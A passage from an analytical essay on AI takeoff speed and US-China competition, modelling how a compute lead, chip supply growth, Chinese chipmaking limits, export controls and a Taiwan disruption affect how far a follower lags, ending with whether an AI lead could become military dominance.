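Christiano had objected that competitors that trade should grow faster than a company that keeps its inventions to itself, because that company has less to sell and so less money for equipment and other people's technology. He also thought that AI progress came mostly from compute, energy, data and other software, which money can buy, and less from a few brilliant people talking to one another. A project with more compute than everyone else combined would need a large share of the world's spending, and he thought it would then be more like a coalition of states.

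Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. He expected this to take less and less time as progress accelerated. Kokotajlo pointed out that a government could tax its whole economy to pay for a secret project, so the project would not need to sell anything. He also thought investors might support a secretive company for several years. A company might also sell the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine, though distillation makes this harder for AI companies.

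Another critic noted that the 30-year figure came from countries that already made up a large part of the world. An AI project spending $1 billion a year was about one hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy and would have to double 17 times to match it. AI companies have since grown much larger. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, or about $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. By the same crude measure, Anthropic would still have to double in size about 11 times. A company that size can affect the balance between states, but its compute is only part of its country's total.

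### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

Christiano emphasizes things money can buy, so the supply of new chips matters. If the computing power added each quarter keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. At that rate, the chips that exist at onset will make up 80 percent of the stock after three months, 40 percent after one year, 16 percent after two and 1 percent after five. These figures assume nobody retires any chips.

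Owners will probably retire some of the onset chips. *AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that chips lose their economic value faster than the five or six years accountants often assume. Where electricity is scarce, a data center can do more with the same power by replacing its H100s with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The research firm Alpine Macro takes the opposite view, according to Fortune (2025), citing strong demand for old chips to run trained models and better software that has made Nvidia's five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was at first. If owners had switched off half of the onset chips after two years, the onset chips' share of the stock would be 9 percent instead of 16 percent.

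The original chips lose importance even faster as a way to run AI researchers. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which also takes account of memory and the connections between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The chips from the start of the year supplied only 22 percent of that capacity by the end.

In a three-month takeoff, both sides do most of their work with the chips they already have, while in a five-year takeoff they do nearly all of it with chips they acquire after it begins. A large initial stock of chips matters in the five-year takeoff only if it helps the leader keep getting more chips than the follower.

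### The lag when both sides keep adding chips

The earlier calculation with the growth equation assumed that both sides' stocks of chips stayed fixed. Suppose instead that both stocks grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, so the leader always has seven times the follower's compute. The two sides start with equal software, neither copies the other, and AI does all the research.

In the equation, the pace of research depends on how good the software already is and on compute raised to the power λ. Both sides pass through the same stages of software, so each needs the same total of compute^λ, added up over time, to finish takeoff. How quickly ideas get harder to find affects the follower's lag only by changing how long the leader takes.

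If the leader takes T years, its total is proportional to 2.5^(λT) − 1. The follower builds up its total only 1/7^λ as fast at any given date, so its own finishing time t must satisfy:

2.5^(λt) − 1 = 7^λ × (2.5^(λT) − 1)

With λ at 0.5, 7^λ is about 2.65. For a one-year takeoff, the right-hand side is 2.65 × 0.581, or 1.54. The follower finishes when 2.5^(t/2) reaches 2.54, which takes 24.4 months. The table gives the results for other takeoff lengths.

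| Leader's takeoff (T) | 2.5^(T/2) − 1 | Multiplied by √7 | Follower's takeoff (t) | Lag | Lag as share of leader's takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.121 | 0.321 | 7.3 months | 4.3 months | 143% |
| 1 year | 0.581 | 1.54 | 24.4 months | 12.4 months | 103% |
| 5 years | 8.88 | 23.5 | 83.8 months | 23.8 months | 40% |
| 10 years | 96.7 | 256 | 145.3 months | 25.3 months | 21% |

*An illustration, not a forecast: sevenfold compute lead, λ = 0.5, both stocks growing 2.5 times a year, no copying.*

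With fixed chips, the follower needed 32 months to do what the leader did in 12. Here it needs only 24, because it does the later work with many more chips than it started with.

The lag can never exceed about 25 months, the time a stock of chips growing 2.5 times a year takes to become seven times as large. After 25 months, the follower has as many chips as the leader had at onset. Even if it had done no research until then, it could repeat everything the leader did, with the same number of chips at every stage, and finish 25 months later. The actual lag is shorter because the follower does research during those months too.

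The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, derives the same formula for a laboratory that cuts its research budget. In Gan's scenario, where compute doubles every six months, halving the share used for research delays the end of an 18-month takeoff by only about four months, because the laboratory has more compute when it reaches the later stages. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a laboratory that starts a year late. The laboratory can retrace the original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, because its total compute has quadrupled during that year.

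*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) cites forecasts from the AI Futures Project's model of how long takeoff will last, measured from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts. The median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months, which would give lags of about 10 to 16 months in this calculation. But the forecasts also include a one-in-ten chance that takeoff lasts longer than 3.6 years in the fastest forecast and 15.5 years in the slowest.

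### Which assumptions matter

The next table changes the assumptions. Every row except the first departs from the original calculation only in the way described.

| Assumptions | 3-month takeoff | 1-year takeoff | 5-year takeoff | Longest possible lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 4 | 12 | 24 | 25 |
| λ = 0.3 | 2 | 8 | 20 | 25 |
| λ = 0.8 | 8 | 18 | 25 | 25 |
| Leader has 2.2 times the compute | 1 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
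| Both stocks grow 1.5 times a year | 5 | 16 | 42 | 58 |
| Both stocks grow 3.3 times a year | 4 | 11 | 19 | 20 |
| Follower starts six months behind | 13 | 17 | 24 | 25 |
| Leader's stock grows 3 times a year, follower's 2 times | 5 | 16 | 52 | No limit |
| Leader's stock grows 2 times a year, follower's 3 times | 4 | 10 | 6 | 12 |

*Follower's lag in months when the leader finishes takeoff in the time shown.*

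The value of λ, which nobody knows well, can change the lag by a factor of four in a three-month takeoff. It has little effect in a five-year takeoff, because the longest possible lag depends only on the compute ratio and the growth rate. A 2.2-fold compute advantage, roughly what OpenAI would have over a Chinese project that pooled two-thirds of China's compute, never produces a lag of more than ten months.

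If the supply of chips grows faster for both sides equally, the lag shortens because the follower reaches the leader's old level sooner. Estimates of past growth depend on the period and the chips that analysts include. Epoch AI found that computing power from Nvidia chips alone had grown about 2.3 times a year since 2019, and that computing power from all major designers' chips had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Growth may have been slowing further at the time of the October estimate of 2.5 times, but the evidence was not statistically significant and may have reflected a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation began.

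A head start matters a great deal in a short takeoff and very little in a long one. Chinese models are already at least six months behind American ones. If the follower starts six months behind, it ends a three-month takeoff 13 months behind instead of 4. In a five-year takeoff, the same head start adds less than three weeks to the final lag. These estimates extend the equation to the six months before onset, when people still do much of the research, so the figure for the short takeoff is particularly rough.

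The last two rows matter most for a long takeoff. The lag has no upper limit if the leader's stock grows faster than the follower's, and the follower eventually overtakes the leader if its stock grows faster. For takeoffs of a year or less, plausible differences in growth change the lag by only a few months.

### The same lag can hide a larger gap

In the original calculation, a slower takeoff lengthens the lag from 4 months to 24, but the lag becomes a smaller part of the transition. When the leader completes a three-month takeoff, the follower has reached the point that the leader passed after five weeks. In a five-year takeoff, the leader passed that point after more than three years.

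How much more capable a lead in time makes the leader depends on how fast AI is improving. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan measures capability from 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. With the same compute, AI at the top of the scale makes research ten times as fast as AI at the bottom. In an 18-month takeoff, the leader spends about 15 months on the first half of the scale and three on the second. By Gan's equations, a follower that is always six months behind trails by 6 percent of the scale at the start of takeoff and by 71 percent when the leader reaches 1.

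Stretching the same takeoff to five years reduces the value of a lead less than one might expect. The follower is 9 percent of the scale behind after four years but 57 percent behind after five. More compute and better AI speed up the research throughout, so the leader reaches the middle of the scale only in month 55. A takeoff that looks slow for years could therefore end with a few months in which a modest time lead is worth a great deal. These percentages depend on the assumed tenfold gain in research speed, and AI capability has no natural unit, so the growth in the gap is more informative than its exact size.

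*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with stronger acceleration. If the returns to AI research stayed near the central estimates from three subfields and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Five weeks would then bring as much progress as a year does now, so a follower five weeks behind would face the same capability gap as one a year behind today.

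Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also expects faster self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. Ord emphasizes how long one round of the feedback loop takes, from building a better AI to using it to build the next. A follower four months behind is a little more than one generation behind if a round takes three months, but about nine generations behind if the leader can shorten a round to two weeks.

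Kokotajlo was right in 2019 that a short lead can be worth more when progress is fast. Sharing work would reduce both the capability gap and the time lead, so his later correction matters most if the two sides still have access to much of each other's work. If the leader keeps its secrets, the capability gap will keep growing even if the time lead stays constant.

### What the follower can do with more time

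A longer takeoff gives the follower more chances to steal the leader's software. If the follower steals all of it and can use it at once, the two sides have equal software again, and the first table applies from that day. In a five-year takeoff with no copying, the follower finishes 24 months behind. A theft one year before the leader finishes would cut that gap to 12 months, and a theft three months before would cut it to four. In a three-month takeoff, the follower would have to steal the software almost immediately to get a similar benefit.

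Steady copying through papers, employees and distillation would also reduce the lag. Gan models this by letting the follower close 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month on top of its own research. In the model, copying initially accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress, a share nobody has measured. Gan chose parameters to fit the AI Futures Project's suggestions that a follower would be four to eight months behind and would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up takes longer than the original lag because there is less left to copy as the gap narrows.

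Gan's figure may overstate the importance of copying for China. It implies that the follower's own research is only as productive as it would be with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. China has about 14 percent of America's compute, and a pooled Chinese project could have almost half as much as OpenAI. With λ at 0.5, having 14 percent of the leader's compute would make the follower's own research almost three times as fast as in Gan's model, so the follower would lose less if leaks stopped.

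A slow takeoff also gives the follower time to build more chips. In the last row of the table of assumptions, the follower's stock of chips triples each year while the leader's doubles, so the follower has more chips after 4.8 years. The leader has done a lot more research by then, so the follower's AI catches up only if takeoff lasts almost seven years. The strategists Astral Codex Ten describes allow about ten years to catch up with American chip production. If they are right, catching up would help them only if takeoff is very slow or begins well into the 2030s.

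### Whether the leader's advantage would compound

The leader can also use the extra time in a slower takeoff to buy more chips. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a rapid takeoff could happen inside AI laboratories before the wider economy makes much use of the results. A laboratory would then have no time to sell its new AI, spend the income on chips and put them to work. In a takeoff lasting five years, it could do this many times.

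Something like this is already happening among American companies. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to almost 100 times that in late 2026. It is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's bill for cloud computing was just over 40 percent of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, also according to Epoch AI. If spending kept growing at these rates, Anthropic would catch up in about three years. This shows that a better product can attract enough money to make up for a smaller stock of chips. American companies, however, have both more chips and more capable models than Chinese companies, so the same process would favor the United States, which is already ahead.

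So far, America's lead over China in new compute seems about as large as its lead in total compute. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025, and estimates that export controls made compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. These figures imply that American companies bought roughly six times as much new compute, close to their sevenfold lead in total compute. It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming, as the original calculation does, that both stocks grow at the same rate.

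If American compute tripled every year and Chinese compute only doubled, the lag after a five-year takeoff would be 52 months instead of 24. The lag would be at least 58 percent of the length of takeoff, however long takeoff lasted, so a longer takeoff would no longer make the lag negligible by comparison.

The United States can't sustain such a difference just by investing more. It already has 72 percent of the world's compute, so its stock can outgrow the world's for only a short time before it has nearly all of it. The ratio can keep widening only if something holds back China's growth. Export controls might do this for some years. The AI Futures Project thinks that, depending on enforcement, the American lead could be slight in 2027 and fade to almost nothing by 2030, or be strong and last until 2035 or later.

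Money is another limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. The companies would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings to keep expanding at that pace. Epoch AI expected total spending on AI infrastructure to approach $1 trillion a year, about 3 percent of American GDP. Once the leading laboratories have little compute left to take from other users, quadrupling their own compute every year would require total spending to more than double annually. That is possible only if AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

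Earning money from AI also takes chips away from research. Suppose the leader uses half its compute to serve customers, and the income lets its total compute triple each year instead of growing 2.5-fold. The follower uses all its compute for research and keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. If the leader could have finished takeoff in one year by using all its chips for research, serving customers makes it take 15 months and shrinks its lead over the follower from about 12 months to nine. Serving customers delays a five-year takeoff by less than a month and shortens a six-year one by about a month. Under these assumptions, keeping customers speeds up the leader's research only if takeoff lasts longer than about five years.

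## Whether a lagging state can build enough chips in time

A follower with a seventh of the leader's chips can catch up during a long takeoff if it adds chips faster than the leader does. China's own factories are far from adding chips that quickly. They have enough electricity but lack good lithography machines and advanced memory, and in 2026 the memory shortage limits them most.

### What limits Chinese production

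An AI chip combines logic, which does the calculations, with memory, which supplies the data. To make one, a company needs a design, lithography machines that print the circuits on a silicon wafer, a factory that gets enough working chips out of each wafer, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging plant that joins the memory to the logic. Extra capacity at one step cannot make up for a shortage at another.

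Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, does best at connecting them. Epoch AI reports in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* that Huawei plans to ship systems in 2026 that link up to 8,192 chips over its fastest network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Distant chips in such a large system communicate less well, so good software matters more, and Huawei's software is poor. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips.

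Lithography limits how much computing power fits on each chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and it does not ship them to China. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's chips, uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines and has to print the finest patterns in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the process that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead through 2030.

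Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, cites a September 2026 CNAS estimate that only 26 percent of SMIC's 7-nanometer chips work, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. At those rates, TSMC gets about three and a half times as many working chips as SMIC for the same number manufactured.

Larger pieces of silicon are more likely to contain a defect, so designers tend to use smaller ones when yields are low. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, used two pieces of about 665 square millimeters each. TSMC made many of these pieces. The Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC, uses two pieces of about 400 square millimeters each. Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C is equivalent to about 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 to about half of one, so Huawei's chips became weaker as it moved more of its production from TSMC to SMIC.

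HBM consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the logic busy. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to use it up in 2026. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has begun producing HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022. According to Hindustan Times, only a fifth of CXMT's output is usable.

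The table breaks down Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production by the memory each chip uses. The last column counts each 950 as half an H100 and assigns the rest of Epoch AI's total to the 910C.

| Chip and source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR, slower non-HBM memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C, stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
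| Ascend 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips in the same year, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and only 6 percent at the most favorable end of Epoch AI's range. Foreign HBM accounts for more than two-fifths of Huawei's total.

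Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese HBM alone, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia. The estimate assumes that CXMT increases its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home, at an implausible cost of more than $40 billion, its output would be only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

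The 1 percent figure probably understates Huawei's total output, because it leaves out chips like the 950PR that need no HBM. Huawei's published plans include no further chips of this kind, but it could change those plans if memory stayed scarce. The 950PR is designed for processing prompts, however, and is less suited to generating text, which depends more on memory speed. Automated researchers that reason at length would generate a lot of text. Other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, make AI chips, but they compete with Huawei for the same memory.

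Memory should become less of a constraint after 2026. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, counting only Chinese HBM for Huawei. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from less than threefold to ninefold over the same period, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. The overall gap in computing power should therefore fall only from about 200-fold to 100-fold.

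Huawei hopes to make up some of this through packaging. China has decades of experience assembling chips, and American controls do not cover much of the equipment for bonding one piece of silicon directly to another. Huawei plans to stack layers of logic this way to fit in more transistors without better lithography. Its first AI chip with stacked logic is due in 2030, about two years after Nvidia's.

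### Power and data centers

Heffernan thinks energy, more than chips, will settle the contest. China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, and Morgan Stanley expects American data centers to be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. OpenAI's data centers ran about 1.7 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 gigawatts. At that rate, 49 gigawatts would support about 44 million, more than the entire US stock at the end of 2026, so a shortage this large could seriously slow the growth of American computing power.

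Replacing old chips would ease the power shortage. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of its previous generation. China is short of chips instead. By Heffernan's own estimate, all the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use no more than about a tenth of China's data-center capacity by the end of 2026. The AI Futures Project was right that a country needs chips before it needs the power to run them.

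Huawei's data center at Horinger had an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents running on 170 megawatts in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, nearly twice as much as OpenAI's data centers used. Epoch AI's projection for the next new building, which will use the Ascend 950, works out to about 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Cheap electricity makes such inefficient chips affordable, but Horinger still has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about 12 percent of what Colossus 2 has now.

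Data centers also take time to build. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building started operating in June 2025. Later buildings have taken about two years from the start of construction to nearly full capacity. A data center started at onset would therefore come too late for a one-year takeoff. However, China has spare data center capacity for any chips it can get.

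### Chinese chip dates and takeoff dates

In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected takeoff in 2027 or 2028, before it thought Chinese factories would be ready. It forecast that China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if American export controls stayed weak, but perhaps not until the late 2030s if the United States enforced them strictly and extended them to equipment and components. It therefore conceded that a takeoff in the 2030s would favor China.

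The early date still looks reasonable if "significant" means a large number of chips, but parity with the United States would take longer. Epoch AI considered an optimistic case in which China produces 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That would be more than half of what Nvidia is making in 2026, but only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

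In this scenario, Huawei's output grows almost fourfold a year between 2028 and 2030. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia's output roughly doubles each year between 2026 and 2028. If both rates continued, Huawei would match Nvidia in about 2036. Neither rate is likely to last that long, but the date is consistent with a forecast by the policy researcher Nick Brown, who discusses his study of lithography exports in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*. Brown thinks China could approach or reach parity in AI chipmaking within a decade if it keeps importing lithography machines at the present rate.

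Some forecasts are more favorable to China. The consultancy Futurum, in *Escape Velocity*, expects China's AI processors to become independent of foreign suppliers in 2027 or 2028, and its advanced memory in 2028. Even if Futurum is right, China may make so few chips that it remains far behind in total compute. In a discussion of the Huawei paper *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a commenter who writes as one of the creators of *AI 2027* gives China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States after 2030, because by then China might have its own EUV machines while power shortages hold America back. Epoch AI also thinks Chinese EUV machines are unlikely before 2030. Progress on simpler machines gives little reason to expect them sooner. A Chinese company announced a 28-nanometer DUV machine in 2023, but according to Heffernan nobody has used it yet.

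A takeoff that began in 2027 or 2028 would come at a bad time for China. Its stockpile of foreign memory would be gone, its access to foreign cloud computing would be shrinking, and its own memory makers would still be expanding. The Institute for Progress forecast implies that China's supply, excluding rented foreign chips, would grow about 1.7-fold in 2027, from 3.6 million H100-equivalents to 6 million. The earlier calculation of the follower's lag assumed both countries' stocks grew 2.5-fold a year. If China's grew only 1.7-fold a year, its lag after a one-year takeoff would increase from 12 months to 17. After a three-month takeoff, it would increase by less than a month. After a five-year takeoff, it would increase from two years to five, but this probably overstates the increase, because China's production should speed up toward 2030.

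### Export controls as a lever

Export controls slow the growth of China's stock of chips but don't remove the chips it already has. Controls on finished chips and cloud access take effect fastest, and those on chipmaking machines slowest.

American policy on finished chips has gone back and forth. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that on December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced plans to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so each one counts as one H100-equivalent. The 1.12 million H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba wanted for their data centers in Southeast Asia would have provided more computing power than all the chips Huawei will make in 2026.

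Beijing then restricted foreign chips itself. Hindustan Times reports that China has in effect blocked imports of the H200 to make companies buy domestic chips. According to sources quoted by Reuters, regulators have also told new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese chips. These policies help Huawei, which expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

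Refusing the H200 makes sense if China has ten years to build up its own industry, but much less sense if takeoff begins in 2027, because a million extra chips would then be worth more to China than a million future customers for Huawei. The policy suggests that Beijing either expects a later takeoff or doubts that compute will matter so much. Beijing can still reverse the policy fairly quickly, because many H200s are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong.

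Smuggling weakens the controls, and other governments can help stop it. Taiwan does not treat the unauthorized export of AI chips to China as a crime. *Тайвань рассматривает ужесточение ограничений на продажу чипов для искусственного интеллекта в Китай* (2026), citing Taiwan's economy minister, reports that the government plans to make it one and to cover AI servers too. The minister did not say when. The AI Futures Project complained in 2025 that the American agency enforcing chip controls had a budget of only about $200 million.

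The largest gap is in equipment. China imported about 90 immersion lithography machines, the most capable kind of DUV machine, in each of 2024 and 2025. According to ChinaTalk, that was nearly two-thirds of the immersion machines ASML exported. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would restrict the sale and servicing of these machines. Brown thinks cutting off imports could preserve the American advantage into the 2030s. A cutoff would hardly affect a takeoff in 2027, since the machines already in China could keep running for a while. For a takeoff in 2033, it could matter more than any restriction on chip sales.

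China can retaliate by cutting off materials that American chipmakers need. More than 5 percent of their equipment and materials come from China, which also has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, according to Ruberry's *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (2026). After China stopped exporting rare earths and magnets to the United States, the American commerce secretary said that Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to restart the shipments, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Brown thinks restricting lithography machines gradually would be less likely to provoke another cutoff.

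### Whether controls speed up self-reliance

Many critics think the export controls will defeat their own purpose. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review says they constrain China in the short term, but expects them to make it less dependent on the West and so less vulnerable to later pressure. Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's chips have to use Huawei's, and they then report problems and help improve the software. Nvidia became dominant partly by working with demanding customers in this way, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei could do the same, although the process has only just begun.

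Controls could also weaken the American companies that supply China. ITIF (2025), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, estimates that the American chip industry would cut its research spending by about 24 percent, or $14 billion, if it lost the whole Chinese market at once. South Korean, European and other companies would pick up many of the lost sales.

That estimate covers the whole semiconductor trade, but controls on AI chips affect only part of it. Nvidia's chief executive said in May 2026 that the company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market, yet Nvidia has no difficulty selling its chips elsewhere. Losing Chinese customers therefore seems unlikely to slow its research much.

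When Washington offered China H200 chips, Beijing blocked them to protect its own producers, which is good evidence against the idea that selling chips would keep China dependent. Huawei already has more customers than chips, so it is limited by supply rather than demand. Revenue from more customers could pay for research, but it would not get SMIC an EUV machine or triple CXMT's yield. Blablová and Rahman expect Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

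The critics have a better case about the long run. Being cut off gives Chinese companies a reason to develop machines and materials that they would otherwise have bought, and once they succeed, the United States loses that source of leverage. Whether the short-term gain is worth this loss depends on when takeoff happens. A policy that denies China most of its new compute until 2031 but makes its industry fully independent by 2035 would help the United States if takeoff ended before 2031. The same policy could leave the United States worse off if takeoff started after 2035.

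Selling lithography machines to China also makes it less dependent, because each machine increases what SMIC can produce without further help. An American official who accepted the critics' argument might therefore allow sales of finished chips but not of machines. If takeoff happens in the next two years, the opposite policy would be better.

### Automated research in the chip industry

Nobody has measured how much automated research would speed up chip design and production, but with the industry's current lead times, any gains would be slow to begin. Epoch AI assumes that an AI chip takes five months to make, counting from the start of work on the wafer. A three-month takeoff would therefore end before any chips could be made from a design finished on its first day. In a one-year takeoff, better chips might be available for the last few months. New chip factories take several years to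 build, so unless construction became much faster, they would help only in a long takeoff.

Software for existing chips could improve much sooner. On identical hardware, changing the software can make a trained model run several times as fast, and sometimes more than ten times as fast. Huawei's software is far less mature than Nvidia's, so AI that writes good low-level code might help Huawei's customers more than Nvidia's. China's researchers would then get more work out of the same chips, though the country's stock in H100-equivalents would not increase.

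The leader would gain more computing power from a better design in absolute terms. A design that doubled the computing power of every wafer would add 23 million H100-equivalents to Nvidia's 2026 output, but less than 1 million to Huawei's. The leader's AI would also probably be better at finding such designs.

China has more to gain from fixing problems that other companies have already solved. If SMIC raised its yield from 26 percent to TSMC's 90, it would get about three and a half times as many working chips from the same wafers. TSMC could raise its yield by at most about a ninth. CXMT would quadruple its usable HBM3 by raising the usable share from a fifth to four-fifths. Even then, Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM would be about a fiftieth of Nvidia's instead of a two-hundredth. Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 already includes some improvement in yields, so automated research would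 not add the whole gain. Engineers also have to test each change on real wafers, and faster AI researchers cannot do much to speed up a wafer's trip through the factory.

A physical limit on chip performance would help the follower too. A senior Huawei scientist has argued that Nvidia will soon reach the same limit that Huawei faces, according to The Next Web's *Huawei scientist says Nvidia will soon hit the same chip wall*. Nvidia can still improve its chips this decade, since TSMC plans two denser generations by 2029 and Nvidia expects to stack logic as well. But faster research could bring the leader to such a limit sooner, giving the follower time to catch up.

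China's industrial strength would count for more if AI-controlled robots could build chip factories, power stations and more robots. China leads the United States in installing industrial robots, according to Heffernan, and it builds power plants faster. But American companies have more money to invest. Goldman Sachs projected that five of them would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for four large Chinese companies.

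If China started with one twenty-fifth of American chip output, and robots let it double its output every nine months while American output doubled every 18, it would need seven years to overtake. Robots also cannot build an EUV machine until someone in China, human or AI, has worked out how to make one. Faster construction is therefore a serious advantage in a ten-year takeoff but not in a two- or three-year one, unless China already makes good chips in large numbers when takeoff begins.

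Much of the American production loop would take place outside the United States. ASML's machines come from the Netherlands, most HBM from South Korea and most advanced logic from Taiwan. The United States is trying to bring more production home, and TSMC is investing $265 billion in American factories. But Jacobs writes in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that projects under way would raise American chipmaking capacity by about half by 2030 and still leave the country with only about 10 percent of world output.

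### A disruption in Taiwan

Taiwan makes nearly all the world's most advanced logic chips. A war or blockade would stop most new AI chips from reaching the United States, and existing stocks would become much more valuable. In the earlier calculations for a one-year takeoff, the follower needed 32 months to finish when neither side added chips, and 24 months when both did.

If exports from Taiwan stopped at the end of 2026, China could still add the chips it makes at home. At that point, the United States would have about 38 million H100-equivalents and China could use about 4.6 million. Huawei would add only about a million a year through 2028. If Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030 then came true, China would pass 38 million around the end of 2031. A takeoff before 2030 would therefore favor the United States, but a later one might not.

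This estimate leaves out the chips that factories in the United States and South Korea would continue to supply, and the old chips that would fail. It also assumes that China's production could expand on schedule during a war. China would probably lose its imports of lithography machines and its access to foreign data centers, so it might take much longer to catch up.

China's economy would also suffer more than America's. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the study used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to trace chips through the economy and model a Taiwan shock and a broader decoupling. This kind of analysis counts a car factory that stops for lack of a cheap controller as well as a data center that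 cannot get an Nvidia chip.

The newsletter *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* argues that China is becoming less vulnerable to a disruption in Taiwan while the United States remains exposed. China has banned its major technology companies from buying Nvidia chips, and the newsletter takes this as a sign that Chinese chipmakers have made enough progress for China to do without them. Its argument is compatible with Epoch AI's result if China's AI companies can rely more on domestic chips while the rest of its economy still needs foreign ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* warns that a conflict would threaten the American AI industry. The United States would lose more new AI compute than China because it gets much more from Taiwan.

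The ratio of 2.7 is therefore a better guide to which government could bear a long disruption than to which would have more AI chips. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which American officials and industry representatives worked through a disruption of Taiwan's chip supply. The participants found that there were generally no good short-term responses. RAND concludes that the countries best able to withstand such a disruption have the advantage in strategic competition. Both sides would still suffer serious losses. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 percent of global GDP (Insurance Journal, 2026).

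## When a lead in AI becomes military or economic dominance

A country that leads in AI still has to turn better software into weapons or economic output before it can dominate others. Aschenbrenner thinks it could do this within months, because AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in that time. In *Situational Awareness* he suggests that the first superintelligent systems might be decisive even before the leader deployed them across its armed forces. They could hack and disable less advanced militaries, or direct small swarms of drones that threaten an enemy's leaders.

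His Gulf War example shows what better technology can do against an army of similar size. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. But the coalition had already built its weapons when the war began, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

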